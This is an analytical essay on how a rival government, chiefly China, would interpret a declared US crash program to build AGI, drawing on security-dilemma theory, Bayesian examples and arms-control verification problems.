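# How rivals would read a declared national AGI crash program

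## What a declared AGI crash program is, and why its reading abroad matters

A declared AGI crash program is a publicly announced government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as possible, using state money and legal powers. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive tasks. Since 2024, several American writers and one congressional advisory body have proposed such a program, mainly because they fear China will otherwise build AGI first. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had declared one.

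A rival government's reading of the declaration matters because the program's value to the state running it depends partly on how the rival responds. A state may start a program only because it fears falling behind. If the rival sees a bid for lasting supremacy, it may speed up its own work, steal the results, or sabotage or even attack the machines. The state that wanted protection could then be in more danger. Some analysts think this is likely. Others consider it speculation about a technology that may never give anyone supremacy.

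### The terms

Writers define AGI differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require performance equal to that of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, requires performance at human level or better in all cognitive areas. An example would be a single system that could do the jobs of a tax lawyer, a programmer and most other desk workers to a professional standard. Rendall and colleagues also note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. This disagreement makes a declared program harder for a foreign intelligence service to assess, because experts cannot agree on what would count as reaching its goal.

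Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess engine that no human can beat does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing. Strategists worry about something closer to the system described in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), whose cyberattacks could disable another country's nuclear forces. Proposals for a state program often shift from AGI to superintelligence, because many of their supporters expect AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly.

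A crash program is a state effort that concentrates money, people and authority to reach a technical goal as fast as possible. The model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and cost, by Katzke and Futerman's figure, about $30 billion in today's money. Stargate, a private data center venture that President Trump endorsed in January 2025, is not a crash program, even though investors promised it between $100 billion and $500 billion, because private companies run it and the state does not set its goal. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a US law on industrial mobilization, to compel AI companies to accept government contracts and to control who gets computing hardware. That could shut down the most advanced AI training outside the state project without nationalizing any of them, though she adds that lawyers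 dispute how far the act's powers extend.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and to keep that position. The American atomic monopoly shows how hard it is to keep such a lead. It brought enormous influence but lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Supporters of an AGI race hope for a more durable lead. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has written of an "eternal 1991", meaning a permanent version of the American position just after the Soviet collapse.

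A security dilemma arises when steps that a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and lead them to respond, which can happen even if no government wants a war. In the standard example, a missile defense system protects a country's cities but also lets that country strike first with less fear of retaliation, so its rival builds more missiles.

Preventive action is force or sabotage meant to stop a danger expected later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb and was not about to have one. Preemptive action answers an attack thought to be imminent. The textbook case is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. Katzke and Futerman warn of "preemptive" strikes against a superintelligence project, though an attack on a half-built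 data center would be preventive by the usual test. The distinction blurs as a project nears completion, because a government convinced that its rival was weeks from success might see the last training run as an imminent attack.

### The proposals

The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarizes his reasoning. He extrapolated the growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, and concluded that superintelligence might well arrive before the end of the decade. Once the security agencies grasped the stakes, measures that had seemed outrageous, up to nationalizing the research, would be proposed to the president. He called the state effort that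 would follow "The Project". Much of this is forecast rather than advice, but Rendall and colleagues count him among the writers who have argued that reaching superintelligence first could let a state take over the world. A foreign reader would therefore find both the forecast of a state project and a claim about the power it could bring in the same essay.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of relations with China, used the top recommendation of its annual report to urge Congress to "establish and fund" a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". This is the nearest thing to a draft declaration that an official American body has produced. "Racing" presupposes an opponent, and the Manhattan Project was a weapons program.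 The recommendation gives no defensive purpose and sets no limit on what the capability would be for. But the Commission only advises, and an analyst in Beijing would have to judge how far one sentence in its report reflects the government's intentions.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, published the most detailed plan in April 2025, after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. They write that the right project could give the United States a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage" over its adversaries. They also see the project as protection, because they believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, so a private breakthrough might reach the Chinese military before the American one. And they take seriously the possibility that nobody could control a superintelligence, so they want a lead over China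 long enough to find out whether anyone can.

The plan has three lines of effort. The first is to actively delay China's progress, though asterisks cover the lines that would explain how. The second is to secure American research against theft. The third, which should wait for the second, is to advance toward a superintelligence that people can control. The special forces and intelligence veterans the brothers interviewed told them that security works only alongside a team that attacks the adversary's operations. The brothers conclude that the project must include offensive operations from its first day.

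In other respects the plan is less like the Manhattan Project than its title suggests. The Department of Energy would probably supervise, and private labs would do most of the building. The authors expect it to cost significantly more than the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies were then expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. They think this is more than the government could pay, so outside investors would help fund it and share the returns.

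The brothers expect China to speed up its own programs and disrupt the American one, perhaps beginning with unexplained delays in deliveries of transformers and generators. They want the data center far from towns partly so that an attack on it would kill fewer bystanders. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose any such project, predict much the same hostility. This agreement between supporters and opponents is some evidence of how China would react, but it can't replace evidence of the Chinese government's actual views, because all of them are Americans or Western analysts reasoning about what that government ought to think.

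### What governments have announced

The official program closest to these proposals is the Genesis Mission, which Trump established by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Executive Gov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* reported that Trump told the energy secretary to combine the data, high-performance computing and scientific expertise of all the national laboratories into one coordinated system to improve federal research. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the purpose as accelerating AI for scientific discovery. The mission uses AI to pursue scientific results, whereas a declared AGI program would make the AI itself the goal. A suspicious outsider could still point out that some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, and that computers bought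 for chemistry can also train AI for other purposes.

Officials in Washington now routinely talk of AI dominance. An executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) refers to "our global AI dominance" while setting a policy of cooperating with private companies and strengthening cyber defenses. That month the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in the national security agencies listed the president's AI measures under a heading about driving American AI dominance. The administration has therefore declared dominance as an aim, and it has declared a science program on the Manhattan model, but it has not combined the two into a state effort to build AGI.

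Official American language became even harder to interpret from abroad on September 29, 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing legal definitions stay the same, and according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order uses the legal definition of AI for the new term. "Super Intelligence" in official usage therefore covers the software behind a government website as well as any future machine that might be more intelligent than every human. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". A foreign analyst who counts how often American officials mention superintelligence would see a sudden surge after September that reflected only the change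 in terminology.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same day, uses the term in this broad official sense. It is a voluntary agreement between Trump and the heads of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers, which are internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The Accord adds no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. The Accord is close to the opposite of a crash program because it contains no state project or technical goal and leaves the building of advanced AI to the companies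 already doing it.

China has made no such declaration either, but outsiders have already been quick to infer its intentions from its spending. Within days of the Stargate announcement, news broke of a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, about $275 billion adjusted for local prices. The Harris brothers suggest this could be the first decisive move toward a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

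### The argument in five links

The case for expecting a dangerous reaction to a declared program is a chain of five claims:

1. The rival notices the program.
2. The rival reads it as a bid for dominance.
3. The state that runs the program cannot show that its purpose is defensive.
4. The rival expects lasting harm if the program succeeds.
5. The rival expects to do better by acting against the program than by waiting.

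Each link can fail separately. The first looks the firmest. A declaration is public, and everyone the Harris brothers consulted agreed that a superintelligence cluster's energy demand would give it away. Their intelligence sources thought that spreading the machines over several states would leave the connections between them too exposed. Katzke and Futerman add that foreign services would track the movements of well-known researchers. However, it is easier to notice a building than to know what goes on inside, and a rival used to grand language from Washington might dismiss the announcement as politics.

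The second link fails if foreign leaders do not believe in the technology. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without experience of superintelligence may well dismiss it as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war. Such a government would read an AGI program as an industrial subsidy and its name as exaggeration.

On the third, Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI development because of its dedicated infrastructure. If they are right, outsiders could tell that a project exists but not what its owners meant to do with the result. The Harris brothers hope that public commitments to democratic oversight and to sharing the benefits with allies would make an American project more credible than a Chinese one. Those commitments seem unlikely to reassure a government whose program the same plan proposes to sabotage.

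Skeptics about the technology's military importance dispute the fourth link. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erode any lead. A rival that shared these views would expect the program to be expensive but to do it no lasting harm.

The fifth can fail even when the other four hold, because a frightened government may have no good option. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be certain to stop a program, and they find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. They do not rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Some strategists have proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured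 AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Because the claims form a chain, confidence in the whole argument should be lower than confidence in each link. The probability that all five claims hold is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones holding. If every link has an 80 percent chance, the chain has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 90 percent per link the figure is 59 percent, and at 50 percent it is 3 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the arithmetic only shows that modest disagreements about single links can change the result a lot. A person can doubt the argument as a whole and still find a one-in-three chance alarming when the states involved have nuclear weapons.

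A rival could also act without the full chain. Even if it believed the program was defensive, it might fear that the builders would lose control of what they built, a danger that Rendall and colleagues rank alongside war. The Harris brothers hold that sabotage is just as likely if AI development stays entirely in private hands, because an American company close to superintelligence would be enough of a target. On that view, the capability provokes the rival, and a government's declaration adds little to the danger.

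## What an announcement tells a rival about intent

Whether a declaration adds to the danger depends on what a rival could learn from it. Foreign intelligence services already watch the leading AI companies, so they would already know many of the technical facts in an announcement. They would learn that the government had decided to lead the effort itself, how it explained that decision and how much it was ready to spend. From this they would try to work out whether the government feared falling behind or wanted to dominate others.

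### The evidence a rival would have

Public statements are the easiest evidence of intent to collect and to fake. Governments seeking dominance and governments seeking safety would both call their programs defensive, so a rival learns almost nothing from the label. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A threatening phrase is harder to dismiss, because a government that only wanted protection would have a reason to avoid it. But the speaker may be addressing voters, or legislators who control the budget. The commission that recommended "racing to" AGI was addressing Congress, and an official who talks of AI dominance may mean market share.

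Foreign listeners hear an announcement without the background that domestic listeners have. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a catalog of the mistakes governments make about one another, gives an example from 1941. Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington told the army commander there to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but the commander thought it meant sabotage. Both were part of the same government, and rivals have far less in common. Jervis adds that people who have spent a long time on a plan overestimate how clear its message will be to others. Governments that aren't hiding their intentions tend to assume that everyone can see them, and they attribute another state's hostility to its motives rather than to fear. A government that announced an AGI program because it was afraid of China might therefore take an alarmed Chinese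 response as proof that its own fear was justified.

Spending is better evidence of intent than words because it is costly, but frightened governments spend heavily too. Secrecy is just as ambiguous, since a state would hide its progress whether it planned to dominate others or only wanted to stop thieves from copying its work. The choice of agency might help an outsider a little, since a program under the military would look more threatening than one under a science ministry. A program under the Department of Energy would still be ambiguous, because the department does both military and scientific work.

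Some observers would skip these details and infer the aim from the program itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that opposes a national race, argues that a nation racing to superintelligence probably has an end state in mind, perhaps enough military advantage to effectively take over the world. If Western researchers can reach this conclusion from the strategy alone, a Chinese analyst could too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed MAIM, describes a scenario in which an American project never reaches superintelligence and global power hardly shifts, but Beijing still condemns the project as a bid for strategic monopoly. Though hypothetical, the scenario shows that a rival could object to the attempt regardless of its outcome.

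### How leaders and intelligence services judged past adversaries

In *Knowing the Adversary*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo investigated which evidence governments have used to judge a rival's intentions. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. For an article on the same cases, she drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews.

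She compared three explanations. One holds that observers infer a state's intentions from its military capabilities, and another that they rely on actions that burden or constrain the state taking them, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. Her own explanation, selective attention, holds that leaders trust vivid personal impressions and whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services rely on what they are best at tracking, usually weapons. Selective attention fitted the three cases best.

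Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, left his 1938 meetings with Hitler convinced that Hitler would keep his word. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had decided by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Much of Vansittart's evidence was German speeches, broadcasts and teaching, which a strict theorist of cheap talk would have ignored. Britain's military chiefs inferred Germany's plans from the pace of its rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Germany broke its assurances to him by invading what was left of Czechoslovakia.

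Carter's advisers disagreed in much the same way. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, thought Soviet involvement in Ethiopia in 1978 was part of a larger design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 persuaded Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist, partly because he felt Leonid Brezhnev had betrayed the understanding they reached in Vienna that June. Vance called the invasion an aberration and did not change his view. None of the three men cited the Soviet arms buildup to explain his judgment. The intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they all argued from Soviet military strength.

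Under Reagan, the evidence about Soviet intentions was reassuring. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a lopsided missile treaty, began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. Reagan and his secretary of state had changed their minds by mid-1988, and Reagan often cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits. The intelligence agencies took about a year longer, and Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense until 1987, never changed his mind.

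If these patterns held for an AGI program, a foreign leader would react most strongly to whatever was memorable, such as a president's speech, a comparison with the project that led to Hiroshima, or a personal promise that later proved false. The leader's intelligence service would count chips, buildings and power lines. This would be harder than counting missiles because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI capability is hard to count and current assessments of it are often wrong. Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts assumed certain Soviet intentions when they forecast Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those forecasts. An agency with little hard information about a foreign AI program could easily do the same.

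Her findings are only indirect evidence about how Beijing would read Washington. All three cases involve democracies judging non-democratic governments, because comparable archives from the other side were not available. She also did not test whether the observers were right.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far an announcement ought to move a rival that reasons consistently. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that a rival starts with a 0.3 probability that a state wants dominance and a 0.7 probability that its aims are defensive. The rival thinks that a state seeking dominance would announce a crash program with probability 0.9. A defensive state might do so too, out of fear of losing the race, with probability 0.6. After the announcement, the probability that the state wants dominance is:

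(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The rival's belief that the state is ambitious rises by only nine percentage points, because a frightened state is nearly as likely to make the announcement as an ambitious one.

Now suppose that a defensive state would usually choose something else, such as a program shared with other countries or open to their scientists, and would announce a closed national program with probability 0.2. The calculation becomes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The announcement and the rival's starting belief are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely the rival thinks a defensive state was to make that announcement. A government that wants others to see its program as defensive should therefore care a great deal whether they think it had a realistic alternative.

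Jervis makes the same point with a historical example. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway and took this as confirmation that the ships would try to break out into the Atlantic. Ships sent to invade Norway would have followed the same route at first, so neither country could tell from the sighting which was coming, and the invasion surprised them both. An AGI program meant for defense and one meant for dominance would also look alike for much of their development.

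The starting belief matters as well. The table applies the two versions of the example to rivals with different levels of suspicion.

| Belief in a dominance aim before the announcement | After, if a defensive state would announce with probability 0.6 | After, if a defensive state would announce with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

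In the worse version of the example, a trusting rival ends up less worried than a suspicious rival was at the start. Jervis does not think it irrational to interpret new evidence in light of old beliefs, since nobody can interpret it any other way. He thinks Churchill was no more open-minded about the evidence on Hitler than Chamberlain was, but began with the right theory. He also thinks governments generally overestimate each other's hostility, though he allows that this can be a reasonable policy, because a government may fear trusting an enemy more than it fears an unnecessary arms race.

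Real leaders depart from Bayes' rule. Under the rule, evidence against a belief should weaken it at least slightly, yet Weinberger and Vance didn't change their views. Chamberlain relied on cheap talk, which should have little effect. The example also allows for only two kinds of state. Yarhi-Milo adds a third, an opportunistic state that has no active plan to expand but would take a chance to do so if it expected to lose little. A rival might well put an AGI builder in this group, since success could let the builder expand with few losses.

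### What the announcement implies about success

A rival would also want to know whether the program could work, and how soon. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) separate three things that a US adversary might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. A declaration might weaken the first two doubts while doing little to settle the third.

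A declared national AGI crash program would bring money and legal powers that private companies lack. It would also reveal that a government with access to unpublished research had found AGI plausible enough to fund. Jervis describes leaders who know of a concept but do not believe it corresponds to anything real, and policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction fit his description. A rival's enormous investment might make them reconsider.

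A second set of invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the rival saw a 10 percent chance before the announcement that the program would bring a decisive advantage within five years, and sees a 30 percent chance afterward. For simplicity, assume that the state's aims and its chance of success are independent. Before the announcement, the probability that the state both wants dominance and gets it within five years is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent. Afterward, using the milder version of the earlier example, it is 0.39 × 0.3, or about 12 percent. Even if the rival had learned nothing about the state's aims, the probability would have tripled to 9 percent. A rival that thought government programs were slow and wasteful might instead lower its estimate of the state's chance of success, concluding that the state had handicapped its own companies.

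Governments have often misjudged an opponent's technical progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model called R1 in January 2025, when American technology stocks plunged amid talk of a "Sputnik moment". Later analysis suggested that a simple extrapolation of existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. If a single product could cause that much alarm, a government's formal declaration could lead a rival to greatly overestimate how soon the program will succeed.

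The prospect of success also makes present intentions less reassuring, because a state's aims can change when its leaders change or when power that once seemed out of reach becomes available. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A rival could believe that the president who announced the program had no wish to dominate anyone and still worry about a successor who inherited the result.

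### Declared, secret and private programs

A government could build in secret to avoid the alarm that an announcement would cause. In the first version of the worked example, silence would lower the rival's belief in a dominance aim from 0.3 to about 0.10, because a state seeking dominance would probably have announced its program. That holds only if the rival takes silence to mean that no program exists. If the rival suspects that a state might build in secret, its belief falls much less.

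Discovery of a secret program would be worse than an announcement. The rival would not know how long the program had been running, so it could not rule out that success was close. It would also have caught the other government in a deception, and in Yarhi-Milo's cases leaders reacted strongly to being personally deceived. Discovery is likely because such a project would use so much electricity. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A state with defensive aims would also have a motive for secrecy, since it would fear theft and sabotage, but a rival that had just uncovered the program would be unlikely to assume its aims were defensive.

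Private development with loose ties to the state looks milder because no government has declared a national goal. Foreign observers also learn of it gradually, through product releases, contracts and new data centers. Jervis argues that people find it easier to explain away unwelcome information when it arrives in small pieces, and are more likely to rethink their whole picture when it arrives at once. A declaration would bring the information together on a single day, which may be the strongest reason to think it would add to a rival's alarm even if the underlying work hardly changed.

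Private ownership might reassure a rival less than Americans expect. Jervis finds that governments tend to see other states as more centralized and coordinated than they are. Patell and Guest offer some evidence of this from China. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. American AI companies do have ties to the government. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. A rival that already saw these companies as arms of the state would learn less from a declaration than one that had believed they were independent.

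Rivals can also misread private development. In the late 1880s, according to Jervis, American and German agents in Samoa behaved more provocatively than their governments wanted, and each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders. Similarly, if the head of an AI company boasted of an unbeatable national lead, a rival could mistake the boast for government policy. A declared program would at least let a rival know whose statements counted as policy.

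### Would speed and openness steady expectations?

If uncertainty is the main danger, a fast and visible program could be safer than a slow and obscure one. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for this in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for mistakes. She also expects AGI itself to help once it exists, by letting governments simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate.

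Kreps's argument depends on enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through published test results, the scale of computing used and disclosures about new models. She admits that the incentives for openness may be uneven, because a state that disclosed its progress while its rival hid its own could end up at a disadvantage. She suggests that China might prefer secrecy for this reason.

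Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, sees speed itself as a danger. He argues that competition leads developers to cut corners on safety, and points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also thinks that speed makes war more likely. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on deterrence, diplomacy and military contacts, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information.

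Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If the shorter forecasts are right, a faster program would remove less uncertainty, and governments have less time to prepare for AGI.

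A crash program would also meet only half of Kreps's condition. It would be fast, but its builders would want to hide their methods and results from foreign spies, as the Harris brothers' plan requires. The rival would know that the program existed and was urgent, but could not follow its progress. Kreps wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first, so her argument gives little support to a closed national program. It is more useful as an argument against secrecy and, if a government does go ahead, for publishing test results and computing use.

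Even that much openness might not be enough. Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether computers were doing civilian or military work. And a large shift in power can lead to conflict even when both sides have complete information, as the political scientist Robert Powell showed in work cited by Patell and Guest. A rival that could follow an American program closely would know better how long it had left to act, which on Brundage's timetable might be only a few weeks.

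## Why an AGI program cannot easily show that it is defensive

Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell civilian from military computing. This is a new case of an old problem, which is how a government can show that its preparations are defensive. A government that fortifies its border alarms its neighbors less than one that buys tanks, because forts cannot cross the border. An AGI equivalent of a fort is much harder to find.

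### Jervis's four situations

In 1978 Jervis published a model of when a state's efforts to protect itself frighten others. The model uses two variables to distinguish four situations. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, which roughly means whether it is easier to take a neighbor's territory or to hold one's own. The second is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

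| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. States that only want safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reasons to strike first. | There is a security dilemma, but states can be safe at the same time if they show some restraint. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states buy defenses, and aggressors give themselves away. |

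Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous situation, largely because its leaders believed that attacking was easier than defending. He argued that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the doubly stable situation instead. Beliefs about a technology can therefore matter as much as the technology itself. He thought most periods of history fit in the top right of the table, because attacking is usually harder than defending but few states rely on forts alone.

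Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that even if the line was blurred, some weapons were clearly offensive and others clearly defensive.

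AGI does badly on Jervis's test for whether a weapon is defensive, which is mobility. A fort is the clearest case of a defensive weapon because it cannot move to occupy anyone's land. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to any suitable computer and put to new work. A battleship's purpose is also settled before construction begins, whereas the builders of an AGI could decide how to use it after they finish. During development, there may be no settled purpose for a foreign government to discover.

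A declared AGI program therefore belongs in the top row of the table. Its column depends on what AGI could do to a nuclear-armed state. If the first state to build AGI could disarm its rivals, offense would have the advantage, which is the left column, and the situation would be doubly dangerous. If nuclear forces stayed secure and technical leads were short, the program would fall in the right column and create a more ordinary security dilemma, in which restraint could work. Better-protected nuclear forces would move AGI to the right, and a sudden jump in one state's abilities would move it to the left. A visible separation between military and civilian AI would move it down.

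Even the doubly stable situation might not let a state prove its good intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage encourages all states to adopt defensive forces, so a state has to make large concessions to show that its motives are benign. He thinks states can reveal their motives safely only when observers can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage. Observers can't tell an offensive AGI program from a defensive one, and nobody yet knows whether AGI will give either side the advantage.

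### The dead zone

Jervis examined the line between offense and defense. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, look instead at the line between military and civilian uses. They describe a technology by its distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and its integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

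If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely to find a violation. If the technology is also in use everywhere, a close examination exposes other weapons and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say that a technology with both problems is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Any inspection thorough enough to establish what the technology is for would reveal more than the inspected state is willing to give away.

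The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they began talks in 1978 on banning antisatellite weapons. By then both armed forces depended on satellites, and businesses were starting to use them. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian but struggled to prove was so. The talks failed. But in June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, which by then sat in hardened silos and looked nothing like civilian rockets on open launch pads. Relations between the two governments were the same in both negotiations, so the difference in technology probably helps explain why only one succeeded.

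Some people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe think the comparison fails, even though civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The differences lie in what an inspector would have to do, from the start of an inspection to the end.

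An AI program needs chips and data, and no known measurement of a chip or a finished model can distinguish peaceful uses from military ones. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can weigh and test the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent or less, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, so a sample is good evidence of purpose.

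An inspector has to know how quickly a civilian plant could serve a weapons program. A state that diverts nuclear material must still build a weapon from it, which takes time and specialized work. But Vaynman and Volpe expect armed forces could convert some civilian AI systems in hours, because the change is mostly in software.

Finally, an inspector may learn secrets that the inspection was not meant to reveal. Nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they did not raise any danger to the country's other forces. To find out what an AI model was for, an inspector would probably need its algorithms, its training data and records of its use, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. If the armed forces used the same model,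 this information could also help an enemy find the model's weaknesses.

### What outsiders can see

Foreign governments can learn a lot about an AGI program without inspections. They can count chips, photograph construction, estimate electricity use and watch whom the program hires. As with the announcement, they can use this evidence to tell whether the program is defensive only if a defensive program would look different from an offensive one.

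Chips are the most obvious thing to count, but a large purchase is weak evidence that the buyer is developing advanced AI at all. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that the leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

Owners can also change what their chips do without moving any machines, so a satellite photograph would show the same buildings before and after. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power and let auditors check the figures. In their example, the change they recommend cuts the share a company devotes to making its models more capable from 64 percent to 19 percent and raises the share for serving customers from 19 percent to 51 percent.

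Even auditors inside the buildings would have trouble telling whether the work was defensive. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work makes AI more capable, and concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They preferred to count too much work as capabilities work rather than too little. A suspicious foreign government would probably prefer to count too much work as military.

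Construction and power lines reveal a project's size. Underground halls or air defenses would also reveal that the owner expected an attack, but a frightened state and an ambitious one would both expect that. Jervis noticed that governments worry more about a rival's new railways when the lines have no commercial value, because only an army would want them. By that standard, a huge data center with no customers would look more threatening than one that sold services to the public. Vaynman and Volpe warn, however, that visible commercial activity could also hide military applications.

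Another old test is whether a state has more than it needs to defend itself. In January 1939 Mussolini told Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. He could ask that because people had some idea how many divisions and aircraft a country needed. Nobody knows how much AI a country needs to be safe, so a rival could consider almost any amount excessive.

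Hiring and partnerships are just as hard to interpret. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that its model Claude was running in a top-secret environment to help evaluate risks for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. The aim was protective, as the tests examined whether AI would share sensitive nuclear information. A foreign analyst who knew only that a leading AI company was working in secret with the nuclear weapons agency could easily have concluded otherwise.

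### Even the scale is uncertain

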